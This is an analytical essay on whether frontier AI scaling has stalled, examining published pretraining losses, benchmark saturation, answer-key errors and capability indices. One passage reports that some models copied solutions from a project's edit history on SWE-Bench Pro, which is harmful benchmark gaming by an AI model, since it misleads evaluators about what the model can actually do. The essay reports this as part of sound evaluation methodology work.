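
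## Pretraining loss figures published by the laboratories

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their finished models, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. Outsiders can now see where the loss curve for frontier models flattens. This evidence differs from a scaling ladder because the training recipe changed from one model to the next, and both companies plotted loss against dates rather than compute.

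### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki released OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support a proposal that companies agree on limits to development. The figures describe base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Each model predicts the same held-out text, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code. The text has to stay fixed because some code is easier to predict, so changing the test set could by itself change the figures.

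Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is customary, these models gave the correct token a typical probability (geometric mean) of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

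Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks partly because it stays useful for longer. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2. Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Almost any impressive result at that level would confirm this prediction, which is the weakness Rushing and Gomez-Lavin complained of. The link between loss and mathematical ability is uncertain too. As thezvi objects, everything about the models was improving over time, so the breakthrough at 0.76 doesn't show that lower loss caused it.

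OpenAI concedes four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, which makes it hard to compare companies.
- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the loss floor. Near the floor, loss will fall more slowly, but Pachocki expects each small improvement there to bring a larger leap in intelligence.

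The unknown loss floor is the most awkward of these problems for a falsification test. A sceptic would take a flattening loss curve to mean that scaling had stalled, while someone who agrees with Pachocki could take it to mean that the models were close to the floor and improving quickly. Both need to commit to an estimate of the floor before they can use the flattening as evidence.

### Anthropic's curve

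Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling study, replied for the company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduces the values from Anthropic's charts. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 about a year later. The loss then stayed at 0.279 for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, between June 2024 and February 2025. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225.

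机器之心 describes this as a sharp downward turn in 2026, but the sharpness depends on which models are counted. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only moderately faster, by about 0.025 a year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by about 0.043 a year. But Anthropic included three internal models from 2026 and none from earlier years. Internal models run ahead of released ones, so including them only for 2026 makes the recent fall look steeper. A test based on such a curve should use either release dates or training dates throughout.

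### Equal loss, unequal capability

Anthropic also gave scores on the AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The table lists them beside the losses, which are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
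| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the same figures for the four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points and the loss fell by 0.002. Those changes are almost half of the index gain from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, but little more than 1% of the fall in loss. The three Sonnets gained 10.5 points with no measurable change in loss.

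GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss 0.026 lower, but scored 12 points lower on the index. OpenAI had trained o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering. By loss alone, GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's most advanced model in early 2025. Users mostly found it disappointing, and Transformer quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes that OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

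Anthropic chose the benchmarks for the ranking and tested OpenAI's models itself. It used its best internal settings for Claude and the public settings for OpenAI's models, so the scores don't allow a fair comparison between the two companies. The rise within OpenAI's own series doesn't depend on Anthropic's choices, however. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on the public index, with 90% confidence intervals that don't overlap.

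Loss is still relevant to capability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer comparison because neither had reasoning training. GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which was released nine months earlier. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, a pace that would give 4 or 5 points over nine months. Better finetuning may explain part of the difference, but the pair suggests that lower loss still helped when the later training stages were similar. The mismatch between loss and score appears when those stages change, as they did across the industry from late 2024.

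### The alarm that loss would have raised

Suppose that in early 2023 a sceptic had registered the rule that scaling has stalled if a company's new flagship model doesn't lower the loss by at least 0.01. Under this rule, scaling at OpenAI would have counted as stalled with GPT-4o in May 2024, which improved on GPT-4's loss by less than 0.01, and again with o1 in December. GPT-4.5 would have reversed that verdict in February 2025, and o3 would have restored it two months later. Scaling at Anthropic would have counted as stalled with Claude 3.6 Sonnet in October 2024 and again with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however small the threshold.

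Under a slower rule, forecasters would declare a stall only if a full year passed without a model improving on the best loss so far. They would still have declared one in March 2024, a year after GPT-4, and withdrawn it when GPT-4.5 was released. GPT-4.5's record then apparently stood for about a year, because thezvi, reading OpenAI's chart, finds GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 at a similar level to GPT-4.5. Forecasters would have been due to declare a second stall around February 2026, just as OpenAI's loss was beginning to fall much faster.

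Most of these announcements would have been accurate about the loss of released models but badly wrong about capability. The index scores of both companies' models rose throughout the supposed stall, and Epoch AI found that the best public score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The announcements would therefore have come during a period of unusually fast progress. Waiting longer wouldn't have helped, because the rule measured loss rather than capability. A rule about loss can provide evidence against the loss claim, but drawing conclusions about capability also requires a measure taken after the later stages of training.

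### The steep fall of 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

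The ratio is uncertain because there are few models and the point where the two lines meet was also estimated from the data. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, and reports that METR found no equal acceleration in the capability index. Consistent with this, the AECI scores of OpenAI's models rose by about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, when loss was flat, and by about 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, when loss fell by 0.141. The second interval includes most of 2025, so it doesn't measure the steep period alone, but it shows no sign of a sevenfold speed-up.

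Someone who used loss to measure capability would therefore have reported a stall in 2024 and 2025 and then a runaway acceleration in 2026, although the index rose quickly throughout.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the change. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months each, so OpenAI had time for more of them. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research and then used computing capacity that it had not been using for pretraining. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly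 right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

OpenAI gives a compatible account, attributing most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute and only a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. GPT-6.2 Astra stood at 0.761 in November 2026. At 0.156 a year, a released OpenAI model would reach 0.70 around April 2027. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, that would take until the second half of 2029. Reaching 0.70 by April 2027 would be hard to reconcile with a backlog that was nearly exhausted by late 2026, unless a new source of progress had taken over, such as the AI-designed improvements that Pachocki thinks could arrive in 2027.

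### Could the shape be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports this, doubts this explanation but allows that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

The flat stretch after GPT-4 may partly reflect a change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary can pack more text into each token. This leaves fewer tokens to predict but makes each one harder, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. As an invented example, suppose the new tokeniser needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.859 on the old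 tokeniser, and its improvement on GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. Much of the flat stretch would disappear, and the acceleration in 2026 would look smaller, perhaps fourfold instead of sevenfold.

The tokeniser can't explain everything. GPT-4o and o3 both came after the change, and their losses are still almost the same.

A change in the mixture of training data could also explain the bend of early 2026. In a footnote, OpenAI warns that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code worse than their general abilities would suggest, because of what they were trained on. Conversely, if OpenAI put more code into its 2026 models, or code that more closely resembles its own, their loss on company code would fall further than their loss on other text. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same curve for general text. If the bend appears there too, a shift towards code isn't the cause.

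Anthropic's curve is a partial answer to Ord, because a different company measured different models with its own test. It is flat in 2024 and early 2025, as OpenAI's is, so the plateau is probably real. It offers much less support for the sevenfold acceleration, because the decline in loss across Anthropic's released models sped up by far less. OpenAI's measurement may exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may just have had no two-year backlog to release.

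### What makes two figures comparable

Claude 1, from 2023, has a published loss of 0.313, while GPT-6.2 Astra, from 2026, has 0.761. The lower loss does not show that Claude 1 is the better model, because the companies test on different text and loss per token also depends on the tokeniser.

Microsoft provided the one clean comparison between companies when it tested its base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's held-out code with OpenAI's permission. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, as reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819, in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Both companies use the same tokeniser, so the numbers are comparable. Suleyman calls the access to OpenAI's test set a special case and suggests that companies with different tokenisers report bits per byte instead.

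A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, so the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on how a tokeniser divides it. The conversion is:

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

Bits per byte equals L / (b ln 2), where L is the loss per token in natural-logarithm units, b is the average number of bytes per token on the test text, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts the units to bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 with 4 bytes per token, and another has a loss of 1.125 with 5 bytes per token. The second model's loss per token is 25% higher, but both models come to 0.325 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well.

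Bits per byte removes the effect of the tokeniser but not that of the text. Two companies would still need a common test set that neither had trained on, and a company whose training data contained more code would have an advantage on code. A developer could also shift the figure through ordinary training decisions. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several that can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, including how the learning rate falls at the end of training, extra training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and training data. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by letting it rise. A test that relies on published losses should therefore require companies to disclose these decisions along with the figures.

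### Dates are not compute

Even perfectly comparable losses can't test whether loss falls with compute if nobody knows how much compute each model took. GPT-4.5 shows how much depends on this. Its loss was 3.1% below that of GPT-4o. Under the 2020 power law, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, doubling the compute should lower the loss by 3.4%, from 0.904 to 0.873. If GPT-4.5 took twice the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, its 0.876 is almost exactly what the law predicts. Ten times the compute should have brought the loss down to about 0.806, and then the same 0.876 would mean that more than two thirds of the expected improvement was missing. OpenAI published the loss without the compute, so the figure can't distinguish a success from a serious failure. (The exponent comes from other text and much smaller models, so the calculation only illustrates the problem.)

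The flat stretch of 2023 to 2025 is ambiguous for the same reason. If pretraining compute grew tenfold over those years and loss barely moved, that counts against the loss claim. If companies used their chips for other things, the scaling law predicts a flat curve. The available evidence favours the second explanation. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and You explained in Transformer that OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found ways to get more performance from the same compute than pretraining gave. GPT-4.5, the best-known larger model of the period, did achieve a lower loss.

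The steep fall of 2026 is no easier to interpret, because larger runs, better methods or both could have produced it, and only the larger runs would bear on the loss claim. Anthropic has disclosed slightly more about compute than OpenAI has. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each. But we can't tell from an upper limit for most models how compute changed from one to the next.

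The companies would need to publish only a little more to make a test possible. For two base models with the same tokeniser and data mixture, it would be enough to publish the ratio of their pretraining compute and a forecast of the larger model's loss, extrapolated from a series of smaller models. If the training recipe also changed, the company would need to train a small model with each recipe at equal compute, so that others could subtract the effect of the change before judging the effect of scale.

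## Benchmark scores and why they flatten

Pretraining loss misses what the later training stages add, so a test of the capability claim has to measure how well finished models perform tasks. Most published evidence of this comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. People who announce a stall often rely on weak evidence, such as a benchmark on which the leading score rose quickly and then levelled off. At least six other causes can make a score level off in this way.

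### Equal steps, shrinking gains

The simplest reason benchmark scores flatten is that they can't exceed 100%, a limit that also flattens pass rates in reinforcement learning. Researchers can check for this by giving the same models a harder test of the same skill. If the harder test separates models that tie on the old one, the old test is too easy to distinguish them. If capability had really stalled, the models would tie on both.

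Gains also shrink well before the ceiling, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A common choice is the logistic curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here s is the expected share of correct answers, θ is the model's ability, and b is the difficulty of the questions, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. The table shows eight invented models, each one unit more able than the last.

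| Model | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Logit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | – | −3.01 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | −2.00 |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 3.01 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 4.00 |

On a chart of the scores, progress seems to peak around model 5 and then fade, although every model improved by the same amount. The logit reverses the distortion:

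logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

For model 6, 0.881 divided by 0.119 is about 7.4, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2.00. The last column recovers the equal steps, apart from rounding. So if the score flattens while its logit keeps rising in a straight line, the S-shape explains the flattening, because a real stall would flatten the logit too.

The logit doesn't help much when scores are very close to 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 correct answers raises the logit by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70. One lucky guess by a leading model can therefore look like most of the progress from one model generation to the next.

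### Wrong answer keys

If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, and the highest score anyone can earn is below 100%. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had many such errors. Epoch AI once estimated from a second review of a sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In May 2026, it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%.

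These errors cast doubt on an apparent limit from the year before. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled all the runs Epoch AI had collected on the three easier tiers. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and the paper guessed that those models would not pass 70% even with unlimited attempts. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, only about two thirds were solvable, which is close to the 70% limit. The match may be partly coincidence. Still, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers eight months later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

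Errors in the answer key also distort the logit. Suppose 10% of the key's answers in the invented example were wrong. Models 7 and 8 would then score 85.7% and 88.4%, and their logits would differ by 0.24 instead of 1. Replacing 1 − s in the formula with 0.9 − s restores the difference of 1, but this requires knowing that the true ceiling is 90%. The loss floor causes the same difficulty for scaling laws.

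A clear sign of a faulty answer key is that strong models fail the same problems, often with the same answer. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an example from January 2026, when a fault in the marking program was found to have rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. If experts check the failed problems and find the official answers correct, the answer key isn't causing the plateau.

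Bad marking can raise scores as well. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, labelled 27.4% of the tasks as flawed. Five experienced developers who reviewed the suspicious cases put the figure at 34.1%. Top models had reached 80.3%, more than the share of sound tasks by either estimate, so they must have passed some of the flawed ones. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. Others rejected working code, for example because the task description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

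### A gap between easy and very hard problems

A score can also level off far below the ceiling if the test has few problems of middling difficulty. Suppose half the questions have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 6. As ability rises from 0 to 3, the average score rises only from 48% to 52%, because the models already solve nearly all of the easy questions and still solve very few of the hard ones. On the test in the table, the same rise in ability could raise the score from 27% to 88%.

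Repeated runs can reveal such a gap. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. It solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% across all 32. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no run had solved and tried each another 100 times, but GPT-5 solved none of them. GPT-5 had therefore solved most of the problems it could solve in the early runs, and the rest were either far too hard for it or broken.

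The success rate on each problem shows whether a benchmark score has flattened because of a gap in the problems' difficulty or because capability has stalled. If there is a gap, nearly all the rates are close to 0% or 100%, and new problems of middling difficulty will show that later models are improving. If capability has stalled, many problems have success rates of about 50%, and newer models do no better on them.

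### Contamination and limits on effort

Contamination means that test problems or their solutions have reached the model, either through its training data or during the test itself. It usually raises scores, but it can make later scores flatten. Once models have memorised the leaked problems, only the remaining problems can show improvement. Scores can then fall suddenly on a cleaned-up version of the test. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from a project's edit history. After the firm replaced the test, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 running in Anthropic's.

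The best way to tell whether flat benchmark scores reflect contamination or a stall in capability is to test models on new problems of matched difficulty. If contamination is responsible, models will do much worse on the new problems than on the old ones, and later models may still improve on the new ones. In a stall, scores on both sets stay flat.

A fixed token budget also flattens scores, because the test cuts off a model's reasoning at the limit. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath with a budget of 100,000 tokens and exceeded that budget on 3% of the problems. With ten times the budget, it never ran out and scored 29%. The gain is not much larger than the standard error of about 3 points on this set, but models were exceeding the budget more and more often, so Epoch AI raised it tenfold for all models in November 2025. When a budget is causing a plateau, a rising share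 of attempts hit the limit, and newer models gain more than older ones from a larger budget. If few attempts hit the limit and extra tokens don't help, the budget is not the cause.

Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis in which Epoch AI changed only the program that gives a model its tools. Scores on one coding benchmark moved by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software made for OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard software. Testing two models with different software could therefore hide a generation of progress or make it appear where there was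 none.

### How fast a hard test runs out

FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems can take a specialist several days. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point put 57% on a best score between 60% and 80% by the end of 2026, and only 4% on a score of 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

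| Date | Leading model | Score | Version | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original | −2.9 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original | −0.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected | 2.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected | 3.7 |

The January figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The previous record, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was 19%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Astra also solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

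The corrected tier has 43 problems, but two are public and don't count towards the score. A score of 97.6% therefore means 40 out of 41. The next model can gain at most one problem whether or not scaling has stalled, so its result will have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The last two rows show that any conclusion drawn from scores near the maximum is fragile. The score rose by about 4.3 points a month between July and January but by only 3.2 between June and September, which looks like a slowdown. In logits, however, the monthly gain increased from 0.36 to 0.57, which looks like an acceleration. If Astra had missed one more problem, the later gain would have been about 0.33 logits a month, slightly below the earlier one.

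The steep middle of the series has a different weakness, because the test changed between January and June. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed seven. If all 19 had marked correct answers wrong, a perfect model could have scored no more than 62% on the original version. Adjusting for that ceiling would raise GPT-5.2 Pro's score from 31% to only about 50%, so the changes may explain part of the jump to 88%, but not most of it. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but this can't explain the high score of Claude Fable 5, which a competitor built.

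### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew candidates from 61 reports by large AI developers and from widely cited papers, then added others to cover more languages and formats. The benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old.

Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, it is stagnant. The distinction is useful for a falsification test because a benchmark where the top models are all stuck at 40% might reveal a real limit of current models, while one where they all score 97% probably doesn't.

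Their numerical index doesn't preserve the distinction, however:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s1 − s5) / SE

Here s1 and s5 are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index approaches 1 as the top five scores converge. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so the index can be high at any level of performance. They acknowledge that a high value may reflect the limits of current models rather than mastery of the task.

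By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). That count depends on an unusual choice about the standard error, which is calculated as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, to stop very large tests from dominating. For a test of 1,000 questions with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 86%, this means treating it as having about 32 questions, and the index is 0.79, which counts as high. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be 0.0005, which counts as very low. In the paper's own check using the ordinary standard error, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although their ranking changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

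Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend alone was not statistically significant, but in a statistical model that included all the factors together, age and number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks more likely to be saturated. Benchmarks written by experts were less likely to be saturated than others of similar age. Open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Secrecy may still prevent memorisation, but scores can also rise because models get better at the task.

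### Sudden jumps

Benchmarks can also make steady progress look like a sudden leap. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones abruptly did well. If such jumps are real and unpredictable, researchers can't foresee them from a smooth trend in smaller models, and they can infer little about the next model from scores that have stayed at zero.

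Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a task requires ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If five successive models have 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy on each step, they will score about 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9% on the task. On a test of 100 problems, the first two models would each probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly. Partial credit for each step, or a much larger test, would show steady improvement.

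This explanation suggests that a smoother metric should make scores predictable, but later work found that it often doesn't. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation from the model's probabilities to its score:

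1. The model gives the correct answer some probability among everything it could write next. The logarithm of this probability is closely related to pretraining loss.
2. The researcher discards everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The model's answer is the choice with the highest probability, and it scores 1 if that choice is correct and 0 if it isn't.

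On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the correlation between training compute and a model's result on a question exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step. After the second step, this was true of only about 40%, and the third step weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, a smoother metric that penalises the distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, correlated with compute no better than the rescaled probabilities did, and sometimes slightly worse.

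To forecast a model's multiple-choice score, a researcher has to forecast how the probabilities of the wrong choices change with scale, as well as the probability of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct choice a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong one 8%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gives the correct choice twice the probability but gets the question wrong.

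Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues, had often described task scores as too noisy to forecast. Many forecasters predicted loss from compute and then scores from loss, which lets the errors of the two steps build up. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the score directly:

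−ln Q = A / C^k

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. C is pretraining compute, and A and k are constants for each benchmark. This formula also gives an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, successive scores might be 0.4%, 6%, 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. Someone could report an emergent ability after seeing only the first few scores, or a stall after seeing only the last few.

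They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken scaling law with more constants. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

The two results can be reconciled because Schaeffer and colleagues looked at single questions, while Krajewski and colleagues predicted averages over whole benchmarks, where many of the ups and downs cancel out. Krajewski and colleagues also used one training recipe and fitted their formula without runs that scored within five points of chance. They therefore didn't test whether the formula can predict a sudden jump from chance-level scores, which remains an open question. Some researchers, including Du and colleagues in 2024, argue that certain abilities appear only once loss falls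 below a threshold, which would make part of the suddenness real.

For now, researchers can forecast average scores at a few times the compute they have tested, if smaller models already do clearly better than chance. They can't reliably forecast results on single questions or on tasks that every smaller model fails. A score stuck at zero therefore shouldn't count as evidence of a stall, and a sudden jump shouldn't by itself count as evidence that progress has sped up.

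### Rules for an advance test

**A benchmark should count only while its leading score is between 20% and 80%.** On a logistic curve, a small improvement in ability moves a score of 20% or 80% about two thirds as much as it moves a score of 50%, and a score of 95% less than a fifth as much. This rule must depend on the score, not on whether the score is still rising. Otherwise, someone who believes in scaling could drop every benchmark that flattens, and no result could falsify the claim. A benchmark stuck at 50% must still count until someone shows that a gap in question difficulty, a faulty answer key or another listed cause is responsible.

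The leading score on Tier 4 was below 20% until January 2026 and above 80% by June, so even this very hard benchmark was useful for only about five months. A two-year test of the scaling claim therefore needs several reserve benchmarks named in advance, or an index that combines many benchmarks. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes one candidate, a set of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so the benchmark doesn't need an answer key that might contain errors. But nobody knows how hard unsolved problems are, so the benchmark could easily have a gap in difficulty, and a published proof could contaminate it for later models.

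The organisers should fix the token budget and the surrounding software. The budget should initially be large enough that hardly any attempts reach it. If it becomes too small, they should raise it and rerun the older models with the new limit before comparing any scores. Scores that companies obtain with their own software belong in a separate series.

The parties should agree on how to handle benchmark errors, because few benchmarks have been audited and found sound. In its latest four verdicts, Epoch AI verified one benchmark and found three flawed, and it lacked enough information to judge four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The parties should appoint someone to check disputed answers and agree to rescore every model, old and new, after a correction.

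**Keeping shared problems between versions helps make scores comparable.** When Epoch AI repaired Tier 4, it left 31 of the original 50 problems unchanged. Comparing GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on only the unchanged private problems would remove the effect of the repair but increase the margin of error. If a benchmark is completely new, the organisers can run the same models on both tests while scores on the old one are still in the middle band, then use the results to put the two tests on a common scale.

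## Capability indices and task-length trends

A capability index can outlast the benchmarks in it, because its maintainers add harder tests as older ones saturate. Another long-running measure, the time horizon, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. Analysts have used both to report that progress has accelerated. Anyone who accepts those reports should also accept a stall detected by the same methods.

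### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They apply the logistic curve to whole benchmarks and give each benchmark its own steepness:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is large if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

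1. The researchers collect scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and left out models with three or fewer results.
2. A program looks for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once. A small penalty discourages extreme values.
3. The researchers fix the scale. Adding 10 to every C and D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling every C and D and halving every α. The public index settles this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

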